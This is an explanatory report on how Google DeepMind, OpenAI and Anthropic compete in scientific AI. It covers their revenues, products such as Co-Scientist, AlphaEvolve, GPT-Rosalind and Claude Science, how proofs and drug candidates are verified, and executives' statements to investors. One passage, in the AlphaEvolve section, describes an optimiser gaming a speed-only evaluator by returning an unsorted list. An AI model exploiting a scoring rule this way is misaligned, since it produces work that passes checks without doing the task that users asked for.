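# Competition among AI developers in science: products, motives, and effects on safety and verification

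## The companies, their route into science, and how scientific claims are checked

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train general AI models at or near the highest capability. All three sell AI systems to researchers and publicise scientific results that people have obtained with them. They compete for many of the same customers, and people compare each company's releases with the others'. That rivalry may well speed up useful research. It could also tempt a company to announce a result before anyone outside has checked it, or to loosen the safeguards that keep dangerous biological help from people who would misuse it. The strength of that temptation depends partly on how the companies make money and partly on how long a scientific claim takes to check.

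### Three businesses

Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. Google bought the London start-up DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023. Advertising brought in about three quarters of Alphabet's revenue in 2024, according to its annual report, so the laboratory does not have to fund itself from its own sales. Google builds the laboratory's general model, Gemini, into Search, Android and its office software, and runs it on its own chips. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, also founded Isomorphic Labs, a sister company inside Alphabet that designs drugs. Partners such as Eli Lilly and Novartis pay Isomorphic an upfront fee and promise more if the drug candidates advance.

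OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and charges businesses for using its models. It took in $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In November 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, said that most revenue now comes from business customers and that the company expects to be ready to sell shares to the public in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). A month later a memo from Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure, according to Constantin's *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (2026). Accounts of its recent growth conflict. Constantin cites reports that sales growth has stalled, while The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports a rise of nearly 50% in one quarter, citing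 a person familiar with the matter. Outsiders cannot check which account is right because OpenAI does not yet have to publish its finances as a listed company does.

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss, Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Sacra, an investor-research firm, puts usage charges at 79% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions at 21% in its company profile, *Anthropic*.

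The rivals also have commercial ties to one another. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run, and that all three compete with it for users. Google is also an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers of computing power, so it gains something when a laboratory picks Claude, Anthropic's general model, over Gemini.

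It is hard to say how much of this money comes from science. According to Sacra, Anthropic has not disclosed commercially significant revenue from research. Some may be included in the totals, since the accounts don't separate biologists' usage from programmers'. But the sums for a single project can be small. In September 2026 Anthropic described a search of biological datasets in which about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours and processed 210 million tokens, the word fragments by which the company bills. At the list prices of its Opus 5.5 model, that would cost between $840 and $4,200. If science matters to these companies, current sales to scientists are unlikely to be the only reason.

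### What the companies offer, and when they began

A *scientific AI product* is a model, application or service that a company offers for research. One example is Claude Science, a workbench that connects Anthropic's models to scientific databases and analysis tools. The term does not cover an ordinary chatbot that a chemist happens to use. Some products contain a *specialised model*, built for one kind of scientific task. The best known is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Other products use a *general model*, a language model trained for many tasks, such as Claude Opus 5.5. A general model becomes an *agent* when it uses tools such as code, databases and search to carry out a task over many steps. Claude Code, for instance, reads program files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again.

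A *showcase* is a scientific result that a company publicises as evidence of what its AI can do. One example is the 950-agent search, which helped identify a system of enzymes. Researchers are still investigating what those enzymes do.

DeepMind entered science years before the other two. In November 2020 its AlphaFold 2 system won CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. The system's median score was 92.4 out of 100. DeepMind published the method and the code in July 2021 and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database of predicted structures. Alphabet announced Isomorphic Labs in November 2021. In October 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. The other half went to David Baker of the University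 of Washington for designing new proteins by computer.

The other two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, entered science with general models. In September 2025, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Science, a unit it has since closed. Anthropic released Claude for Life Sciences the next month. OpenAI then launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. Google followed with Gemini for Science in May, and Anthropic with Claude Science in June.

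Each company in that last run of dates may have been responding to the one before, but the same timing could have come about without any of them reacting to another. General models at all three companies were improving at about the same time, and products take months to prepare.

### A proof in minutes, a drug in ten years

*Verification* means checking that a claimed result is correct, that it is new, and that the people announcing it obtained it the way they describe. The time this takes varies greatly between fields.

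Mathematical claims can be checked fastest, at least when they have a *formal proof*, which is written so that a program can test every step. The most widely used program for this is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean borrows an idea from ordinary programming, where every piece of data has a type, such as a whole number or a piece of text, and the computer rejects a program that uses one type where another is required. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of that statement is an object of that type.

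A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, has to be a recipe that turns evidence that *a* and *b* are even into evidence that *a* + *b* is even. Evidence that *a* is even consists of a number *r* with *a* = *r* + *r*. Given *r* for *a* and *s* for *b*, the recipe returns *r* + *s*, together with the algebra steps that turn *a* + *b* into (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*). A small core program, the kernel, then checks that each step of the finished proof follows from a fixed set of rules. This usually takes seconds or minutes for a single proof, but longer for very large projects. Because the kernel checks only the finished proof, the result doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote it, or on how many failed attempts came before it.

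Human readers still have some checking to do. An author can leave a gap under a placeholder or add a convenient assumption, so a careful reader asks Lean to list every assumption the proof uses. It is harder to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's whole numbers start at zero, so 2 − 3 comes out as 0, and a theorem translated without noticing this may be much easier to prove than the original, or may be a different theorem. Still, reading a statement and its definitions is far less work than reading a proof of several hundred pages. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof in 1998 that the greengrocer's way of stacking oranges is the densest possible, a panel of referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a team that built a formal proof using older programs similar to Lean, and finished in 2014.

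Biology has no equivalent of the kernel that checks a formal proof, so predictions and designs have to be tested by physical experiment, which is called *laboratory validation*. Suppose a model proposes a *binder*, a protein meant to attach to a chosen target molecule, which is a common first step towards a drug. The laboratory orders DNA that encodes the protein, puts it into bacteria that then make the protein, purifies the protein, and measures whether it sticks to the target. This takes weeks, and most designs fail. Watson, Juergens, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, tested 95 designs against each of five targets and counted 19% as successes, roughly a hundred times the success rate of their laboratory's previous method. Even a success shows only that two molecules stick together in a test tube, and doesn't show whether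 the protein does anything useful or harmful in a body.

For a drug, that question takes about ten years of trials. Before the trials come the search for a candidate molecule and the preclinical stage, in which researchers test the candidate on cells and animals; together these often take several years more. Regulators then require tests in people, in phases. The trade group Biotechnology Innovation Organization (2021), in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, calculated how long each phase lasts on average and what share of candidates gets through it:

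| Stage | What happens | Average length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Researchers look for safe doses, usually in 20 to 100 people | 2.3 years | 52.0% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients take the drug; researchers look for signs that it works | 3.6 years | 28.9% |
| Phase 3 | Hundreds or thousands of patients take the drug or a comparison treatment | 3.3 years | 57.8% |
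| Review | The regulator examines the evidence | 1.3 years | 90.6% |

Multiplying the shares gives 7.9%, so about eight of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 reach patients, after ten and a half years. The exact rate depends on the method. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) estimated 13.8%, using older data and a method that fills in phases missing from the trial databases. By either estimate, most candidates fail, and Phase 2, where a drug first has to show that it works, eliminates the largest share.

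AI may improve these odds, but the early evidence is thin. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate. Four of ten had passed Phase 2, but that sample is too small to distinguish their success rate from that of other drugs. At the average pace, a drug that entered Phase 1 in the month GPT-Rosalind came out would win approval in October 2036. Companies that release new models every few months cannot wait that long, so their medical announcements will mostly be about drug candidates and laboratory findings. A mathematical proof can be finished, checked and published between releases, which probably helps explain its appeal as a showcase.

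### Correct, new, and whose work?

When an AI company announces a scientific "discovery", it implies that the result is correct, that nobody had found it before, and that the company's AI did a good share of the work. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is new. To establish that a theorem is new, someone has to search the literature, including old papers that state it in different words, and then ask specialists, who may remember a result that the search missed. Researchers can compare a protein's sequence against public databases, but whether a design differs enough from its nearest relative to count as new is a matter of judgement. Language models complicate this further because they were trained on much of the published literature and may reproduce an existing argument without any sign that they are doing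 so.

The AI's contribution is usually the hardest of the three to check. An outsider would want to know who chose the problem, what hints the researchers gave, how many attempts failed, and who picked the good answer out of the bad ones. The company holds the records that would answer these questions and seldom publishes them in full. In Anthropic's enzyme search, for example, the agents are described as having contributed to the identification, which could mean anything from taking a decisive step to usefully sorting data.

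CASP was a well-designed test because the protein structures were unpublished, so no entrant could have copied them, and the organisers compared each prediction with an experiment that DeepMind did not control. Some doubt remained about how much the system had contributed and how much staff had, because DeepMind entered the category that lets staff intervene and reported doing so for a few proteins. Few showcases since then have had an independent referee who held the answers in advance.

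### Kinds of evidence

Much of the evidence on how these companies compete in science comes from the companies themselves, and its flaws vary with the type of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Product documents | What a company offers, to whom and on what terms | The seller writes them |
| Public statements | The reasons a company gives for its interest in science | Speakers pick reasons to suit the audience, though false statements to investors carry legal penalties |
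| Deals, hires and closures | Where money and people go | Companies often keep the terms and the motives private |
| Economic theory | Which effects of rivalry to expect under stated assumptions | The assumptions may not fit these companies |
| Case histories in mathematics and laboratory science | How particular claims fared once outsiders looked | Triumphs and embarrassments attract attention, and ordinary results do not |
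| Benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and usage figures | How models do on set tasks, and how much people use them | Companies choose which numbers to publish, and neither a score nor heavy use amounts to a discovery |
| Safety documents and trials | Which dangerous abilities testers found, and which safeguards followed | Developers mostly test their own models, and independent trials lag behind the newest ones |
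| Policies and disclosure decisions | What a company changed or withheld, and when | Timing alone cannot prove that a rival caused the change |

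## Product documents: what each company offers scientists

Product pages are reliable for prices and eligibility, since customers sign up on those terms. They are poor evidence of how good a product is or how widely it is used. Readers can't tell from a famous customer's name how many of its scientists use the product. Terms also change quickly. OpenAI revised its main offer to academics in November 2026, four months after announcing it.

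### Google: hypotheses, programs and protein structures

Google's main package for researchers is Gemini for Science, launched in May 2026. In *Gemini for Science*, Kohli and Matias present three experimental tools. Literature Insights searches scientific papers and sorts the results into a table whose columns the user chooses. Hypothesis Generation takes a research question and returns ideas to test. Computational Discovery writes thousands of versions of a program, such as a model of how an epidemic spreads, and scores them. Individual researchers register their interest, and Google lets them in gradually. Companies get access to the underlying systems through Google Cloud, which rents out Google's computers and software.

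Hypothesis Generation runs on a system called Co-Scientist, a group of agents that all use Gemini but have different jobs. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A supervisor agent breaks the researcher's goal into smaller tasks and hands them to the other agents, many of which run at the same time.
2. A generation agent draws on papers and data to write the first hypotheses.
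3. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the system doesn't spend all its effort on variations of one idea.
4. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, much as a journal's referee would.
5. A ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time, in some cases by writing out a debate between them, and picks a winner.
6. An evolution agent combines and rewrites the hypotheses that rank highest, and the new versions go back into the contest.
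7. A meta-review agent collects the lessons of the debates, feeds them back to the system, and writes the final research proposal.

The contest uses Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. In the usual chess version, a player rated *A* should beat a player rated *B* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)), so a hypothesis rated 1400 should beat one rated 1200 about 76% of the time. The winner of each match takes points from the loser, and an upset moves more points than an expected win. If a match is worth at most 32 points, a common setting in chess, the higher-rated hypothesis in this example gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it loses. After enough matches, the ratings settle into a ranking without the system having to compare every pair of hypotheses.

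A high rating means that Gemini repeatedly ranked a hypothesis above its competitors. The hypothesis may still be false, and the same underlying model both generates and evaluates the hypotheses. Google DeepMind tries to limit this problem by using most of the system's computing power to check claims against papers and databases. That should catch a hypothesis that contradicts known results. It can't confirm one that nobody has tested, which is the kind scientists want, so they still have to test it in a laboratory.

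AlphaEvolve, the system behind part of Computational Discovery, improves computer programs using scores from a test that the user supplies, not from the language model. Google opened it to all Google Cloud customers on 9 July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain how it works in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. The user provides a *seed program*, a first attempt at a solution, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an *evaluator*, a script that runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve rewrites the marked parts and sends back a candidate, and the user's own computer runs the evaluator and returns the score. AlphaEvolve then uses the best programs as starting points for the next round and drops the weak ones. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to try nearly 6,000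 candidates in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest training jobs.

AlphaEvolve's results can only be as good as the evaluator that scores them. If a team wants a faster sorting program but scores only speed, AlphaEvolve may well find a program that returns the list unsorted, because that is fastest. Coolblue, a Dutch retailer that used AlphaEvolve to predict demand over 28 days, wrote a more careful test. Its score combined the first week with the whole period and penalised forecasts that were too low, because the company wanted to avoid running out of stock. After 200 rounds, the forecast had improved by more than 5%. Even with a careful test, a program can fit quirks in the evaluator's data, so a sensible user keeps some data back for a final check.

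Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote a laboratory at Old Dominion University where AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s formula for death rates, reportedly "with no prior knowledge of that literature". But AlphaEvolve's candidates come from Gemini, whose training data probably included that literature. Anyone can check how well the formula fits the data, but it is much harder to establish that the system found it independently.

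Many AlphaEvolve customers don't use it for science. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists uses in DNA sequencing, quantum circuits and open problems in mathematics, but also in warehouse routing and advertising. Google can therefore make money from the product even if few scientists pay for it.

The AlphaFold Database is older than any of these tools and free for anyone to use, including customers of OpenAI and Anthropic. A biologist can look up a protein and download its predicted structure, with a confidence score for each part. AlphaFold is a specialised model, yet Kohli and Matias believe that "a new era of discovery won't come from narrow, specialized models" but from general agents. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google Cloud will sell specialist AI models built for science* that Google would also offer SandboxAQ's models for drug discovery, materials science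 and chip-making. Offering specialised models is consistent with that belief if general agents use them as tools. Google DeepMind is already testing Co-Scientist with AlphaFold in this way with selected collaborators.

### OpenAI: a model for biologists, and tools that work without it

OpenAI named GPT-Rosalind after Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray images helped reveal the structure of DNA. The model helps biologists choose which protein a drug should act on, interpret genetic data and plan experiments. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for vetted organisations in the United States and extended access to other countries in June. OpenAI announced in an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) that the model was leaving preview on 11 September and that charges would begin on 5 October. Until then, use had been free or nearly free, and it did not count against customers'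 existing credits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*.

GPT-Rosalind is less specialised than its name suggests. OpenAI published the June version with a *system card*, a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI made this version by further training its general model, GPT-5.5, and that the two have comparable abilities outside biology. Even within biology the gap can be small. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that GPT-Rosalind scored 21.6% on the company's own test of long genetic analyses, against 20.4% for GPT-5.5, though GPT-Rosalind used 31% fewer tokens.

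OpenAI charges more for GPT-6 Rosalind, the newest version, than for its general models. *Flagship models*, the company's price list for software developers, puts Rosalind at $15 per million tokens the model reads and $75 per million it writes. GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive general model on the list, costs $10 and $50. For the older 5.5 versions, OpenAI charges large customers $5 and $25. The company doesn't explain the premium on the new model. It may cover the additional training or the work of vetting customers, or OpenAI may be charging what drug companies will pay.

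OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that organisations must apply, describe their research and pass a review to use the model. A subscription does not give them access. Approved organisations receive one of two access tiers with different safeguards. They may use the model in their own research but may not build it into products for others.

Most scientists are more likely to come across the free tools. Alongside GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI released a free plugin that connects Codex, its coding agent, to more than 50 public databases, collections of papers and biology programs. A second plugin, for data from DNA and RNA sequencing machines, followed in June. Both work with OpenAI's general models. In August 2026 the company added Rosalind Workbench, a workspace in Codex and ChatGPT with guided analyses and viewers for molecules and sequences. OpenAI's *Rosalind* still labels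 the workbench a research preview. The workbench also runs without GPT-Rosalind, so usage figures for the Rosalind brand may include laboratories that have never used the model.

OpenAI has two separate offers for universities. The Rosalind Academic Plan gives approved laboratories at US universities free seats with GPT-Rosalind, but no API access, so they can't call the model from their own software. The other offer covers more fields and countries but doesn't include GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI promised free access for 100,000 researchers in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. SiliconANGLE (2026) suggested in July that the programme could help OpenAI earn more from higher education.

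The terms of OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which took effect on 23 November, give an approved researcher three seats for up to twelve months, one for personal use and two for collaborators. Applicants must have published in their field in the past three years. OpenAI won't train models on what participants share by default, but it reserves the right to study how they use ChatGPT and to combine records of that use with public data. The company would then have detailed evidence of how scientists use its products, while outsiders would see only the totals it chose to publish.

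### Anthropic: connectors and a record of the work

Anthropic offers scientists its general model rather than a separate one for biology. Claude for Life Sciences, launched in October 2025, combined that model with *connectors*, which let Claude query other services. One connects to Benchling, where laboratories keep their electronic notebooks, and Claude's answers include links to the original experiments. Others cover PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and 10x Genomics, which makes equipment for studying single cells. Anthropic also began publishing scientific *skills*, folders of instructions and scripts for doing particular jobs.

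The intended buyers include clinical coordinators and regulatory staff as well as researchers. Claude can draft trial protocols, consent documents and submissions to regulators. Drug companies produce a great deal of this paperwork, so Anthropic can earn money from the industry even if its AI never discovers a drug.

Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a more ambitious product, launched on 30 June. The workbench, an application for macOS and Linux, also manages computing power. A coordinating agent takes the user's request, starts other agents where needed, and asks before using new computing resources. The application runs on the laboratory's own laptop or computing cluster. Large datasets stay there, and only the material needed for each step goes to Claude.

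With each figure, Claude Science also saves a record of how it was made: the exact code, the software environment (the programs and versions it ran), a plain-language description, and the full message history. If a chart showed that a gene was more active in tumour cells than in healthy ones, a colleague could open the record, see that the code had discarded a quarter of the cells, and rerun the analysis with them included. Without the record, the colleague might take days to find the discarded cells, or never find them.

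The record shows what the software did, but someone still has to judge whether those steps were right. Claude Science has a reviewer agent that looks for wrong citations, numbers with no traceable source, and figures that don't match their code. These checks are useful, but a figure can match its code and still rest on an unsuitable statistical method. The reviewer is also an AI agent, so it may miss some of the same things as the agent it reviews.

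Anthropic's customer stories include more detail about speed than accuracy. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used Claude Science to write about ten long literature reviews. One such review had previously taken his team as long as two years. Reviewer agents checked the citations, and the team is still working with experts to improve those agents. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, reported finishing genetic analyses in about a tenth of the usual time. His case is stronger than Lecoq's because his group validated the results independently. However, Anthropic chose both examples and gives no error rates.

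Anthropic includes Claude Science in its paid plans, but academics can get it free. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* offers research groups at universities and nonprofit institutes up to 25 seats for twelve months. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, which allow five times as much use, cost $15 a month. Each standard seat also adds $20 a month to the group's shared credits for using Claude from its own software. For larger projects, Anthropic invited applications in the summer of 2026 for up to $30,000 in credits. OpenAI's general academic offer includes three seats, so a group of ten would do better with Anthropic's. Both free periods end after a year, by which time the group may have built much of its work around the product.

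### The offers side by side

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | General Gemini agents, plus specialised models such as AlphaFold | General GPT models, plus GPT-Rosalind, a general model with extra training in biology | General Claude models, which can call specialised models from other developers |
| Intended buyers | Researchers, and companies with problems that a program can score | Drug companies, research institutes, biologists who analyse data | Academic laboratories and drug companies, including their regulatory staff |
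| Published price | AlphaFold Database free; none in the launch announcements for Co-Scientist and AlphaEvolve | GPT-Rosalind: $5 or $15 per million tokens read, $25 or $75 per million written; plugins free | Claude Science included in paid plans; $0 or $15 a month per seat for eligible academics |
| Access | Database open to all; AlphaEvolve open to Google Cloud customers; Gemini for Science tools by registering interest | GPT-Rosalind for vetted organisations; plugins and Rosalind Workbench for everyone | Claude Science in beta for subscribers |
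| What remains for checking | Hypotheses with links to sources; programs with their scores | Analysis plan, quality measures and saved outputs | Code, software environment, description and message history for each figure |

The last row matters most for verification, and the work needed to check a result varies widely. Anyone with an AlphaEvolve program and its evaluator can rerun the program and reproduce its score. A colleague can retrace an analysis from Claude Science or Rosalind Workbench, but judging the method takes expertise. Testing a Co-Scientist hypothesis may take months of experiments.

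All these records stay with the customer. They help a laboratory check its own work, but outsiders benefit only if the laboratory publishes them. Likewise, outsiders benefit from the records behind the companies' own showcases only if the companies publish them. Anthropic sells software that saves every message behind a figure, so recording how much its AI contributed to a discovery should not be technically difficult. If a company leaves out the failed attempts and the hints from staff, the reason is more likely secrecy, the effort of tidying up the record, or a wish to look good.

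### One dataset through the products

A common task in biology helps show how the products differ in practice. Suppose a laboratory has used single-cell RNA sequencing to measure which genes are active in each of 10,000 cells from a tumour. The result is a table with a row for each of about 20,000 genes and a column for each cell. Each entry counts the RNA molecules detected from one gene in one cell.

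The analyst first has to remove bad data from the table. Some columns come from dying cells, which often have few active genes and an unusually large share of RNA from mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy. Others come from two cells that stuck together and look like one. The analyst then groups similar cells and labels each group, for example as immune cells or cancer cells.

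The choice of cut-off can change the answer. A common method measures how far each cell's number of active genes is from the median. The median of those distances is the *median absolute deviation*. If the median cell has 2,500 active genes and the median absolute deviation is 400, a cut-off of five deviations keeps cells with 500 to 4,500 active genes. A stricter cut-off of three deviations keeps cells with 1,300 to 3,700, and might remove a small but real group of unusual cells that could be important in an experiment on drug resistance.

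Anthropic has had a skill for this cleaning step since October 2025. It follows the practices of scverse, a community that maintains free software for single-cell analysis. In Claude Science, the researcher can ask for the whole analysis in ordinary language. The agent loads the table once and keeps it in memory. It also attaches the code to each chart, so a colleague who doubts the cut-off can find and change it.

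OpenAI's sequencing plugin handles the same tasks. It chooses cut-offs from the data, records the filtering and labelling, and warns the user if software is missing, such as the program that detects stuck-together cells. Rosalind Workbench also has the user approve the plan before the analysis runs. A biologist who knows the tissue could catch a bad cut-off at that point, before it affects the rest of the analysis.

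Google's tools are less suited to this job. Kohli and Matias describe a set of skills that connects Antigravity, Google's platform for running agents, to more than 30 databases and tools. The uses they name are protein structure and genome analysis, although a coding agent could also write single-cell code from scratch. AlphaEvolve would suit a laboratory that wanted to improve the method itself, if it had expert-labelled cells to score each attempt against. After the analysis, Co-Scientist could suggest why one group of cells survives a drug.

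The choice of model affects the cost more than the choice of workbench does. Say the agent reads 2 million tokens over the whole job, including instructions, code and error messages, and writes 200,000. These figures are only an assumption, but they allow a comparison at published prices:

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
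| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $12 |
| GPT-5.5 Rosalind | $5 | $25 | $15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Rosalind | $15 | $75 | $45 |

Real bills would differ, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same work, and OpenAI charges at most a tenth of the normal rate for text the model has recently processed. A researcher with a free academic seat would pay nothing within the seat's limits. The comparison leaves out Google, which publishes token prices for its general Gemini models but gave none for its science tools when it launched them.

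All of these sums are for an agent that leaves the table on disk and writes code to analyse it, as OpenAI recommends. Reading the table's 200 million entries once with GPT-5.5 Rosalind would cost $1,000 even if each took only one token, and they would not fit into the model's input.

Even the most expensive model on the list costs far less than the experiment, since preparing and sequencing one sample usually costs more than a thousand dollars. A laboratory that follows up the wrong group of cells could lose months. An industrial customer should therefore care much less about a $30 price difference than about whether the analysis is right, which price lists don't show.

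### Discoveries, reasoning or workflow?

Commentators often assign each company a speciality. Huxiu's *AI大厂进军医药，但资本市场等不了十年* (2026), a Chinese commentary on AI companies entering medicine, describes Google as moving from scientific breakthroughs into drug design, OpenAI as supplying reasoning, and Anthropic as supplying the workflow, meaning the software scientists work in every day.

This is a fair account of how the companies started. Google's reputation in biology comes from AlphaFold, and its sister company Isomorphic designs drugs. OpenAI built a reasoning model for biologists. Anthropic assembled connectors first and a workbench later.

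It works less well as a description of what they sell. Google gives away its best-known discovery tool and sells AlphaEvolve to retailers and logistics firms. OpenAI sells reasoning, but it has also built a workbench that runs without its biology model. It now publicises discoveries too. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 24 November, reported that the company's general models had designed proteins and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. "Workflow" is still the best single word for Anthropic's products, but the company publicised its enzyme search in September and has plans for its own drugs.

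By the autumn of 2026, all three companies were using the word "workbench" for their science products. Anthropic launched its "AI workbench" in June, and OpenAI released Rosalind Workbench in August. In October, *Google Antigravity* (Tian, Bileschi and colleagues, 2026) presented Google's agent platform as an "agentic science workbench" and described using it to search for antimicrobial peptides, short chains of protein building blocks that kill microbes. Each company now offers a general agent that can query scientific databases, run code and follow ready-made instructions for common analyses.

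The number of sources each company advertises is a poor way to rank the companies, because they count different things and a biologist may need only a few particular databases. Google advertises more than 30 "databases and tools", and OpenAI more than 50 databases, literature sources and tools. Anthropic uses the figure of 60 for skills and connectors in one part of its announcement and for databases in another.

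Copying may explain some of the resemblance. OpenAI's tool for cleaning single-cell data came eight months after Anthropic's and has a very similar name. But thousands of laboratories clean this kind of data every week, so both companies could easily have picked the task independently. Academic pricing is equally ambiguous evidence of copying. Anthropic's decision to move existing academic customers to its present prices from 27 August looks like a response to OpenAI's free programme, news of which came four weeks earlier, but Anthropic had been offering academics a discount since at least June.

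The products also work together. Google supplies a skill for running its optimiser, AlphaEvolve, from Anthropic's agent Claude Code as well as from Antigravity. Claude Science connects through Nvidia software to OpenFold3, an open model for predicting the structures of molecules. A laboratory that can mix products this easily has little reason to choose a supplier for its list of features. Striking discoveries may do more to win it over, which would give each company a commercial reason to keep announcing them.

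## Public statements: the reasons the companies give

Executives give different audiences different reasons for their interest in science. They talk to investors about growth and to drug companies about saving time, while scientists and the general public hear more about discoveries and cures. These reasons can all be sincere, since a company can have several and mention the one its audience cares about. But a quotation is hard to interpret without knowing who it was for.

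### What investors hear

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the form a company must usually file before it sells shares to the American public. The form describes the company's business, finances and risks. Turner (2026) quoted the main passages on science in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*. Anthropic puts progress in biology and medicine first among the benefits it expects from AI, and it hopes to see cures for diseases including cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease.

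In its filing, Anthropic also tells investors that "we have started to directly make biological discoveries with Claude". It is far more cautious about the uses of its example, a "molecular machine" that "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". This is probably the enzyme system from the 950-agent search, though in September Anthropic claimed only that its agents had contributed to the discovery.

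That caution probably has a legal reason. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement misstated or left out a fact that mattered to investors, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. An investor who sues over a misleading blog post generally has to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The S-1 therefore deserves more weight than a post on X.

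The extra weight applies to some sentences more than others. A court could test whether Anthropic had made a discovery by October 2026. But the prediction about curing diseases begins with "we believe", and the US Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. The company would risk liability if its leaders didn't hold the belief or hid facts that undermined it. So the filing is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect AI to transform medicine, but much weaker evidence that it will do so.

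Anthropic also admits that promoting AI's wider benefits can conflict with the "natural incentives" of a for-profit business. This is unusually frank for a share offering, but it also protects the company, because shareholders who bought after reading the warning will find it harder to complain if Anthropic passes up a profit. The voting rules give the founders some freedom to do so. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The founders could therefore put money into a neglected disease even if most other shareholders objected, though the rules don't require them to.

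Readers of Anthropic's S-1 filing disagree about how central medicine is to its business. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* presented cures as the company's plan for growth after its share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the core plan was to use AI to build better AI, which Anthropic claims it must do to keep up with its rivals. He also thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. His view of the core plan fits the finances better, since Anthropic has not disclosed any significant revenue from research. The company may still hope to use the better AI in medicine.

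OpenAI has not yet had to file an S-1, so its statements about money come from posts and interviews. In January 2026 its finance chief wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that health and science were among the company's largest immediate opportunities (Friar, 2026). She expected AI's spread into drug discovery and other fields to bring new ways of charging: "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing". Laboratories now pay for tokens whether or not the work succeeds, but under outcome-based pricing the bill would depend on the result. Under an intellectual property (IP) agreement, OpenAI would own some rights in the result. The Information reported that Friar suggested at the World Economic Forum in Davos that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered".

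Some readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim a share of any discovery a customer made with ChatGPT. Kevin Weil, who then ran OpenAI for Science, denied it. He said large organisations had shown interest in such deals, but OpenAI had none and any future ones would not affect individual users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the idea on 3 February, when he said the company might cover a drug developer's AI costs and "get some royalty" in return, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026).

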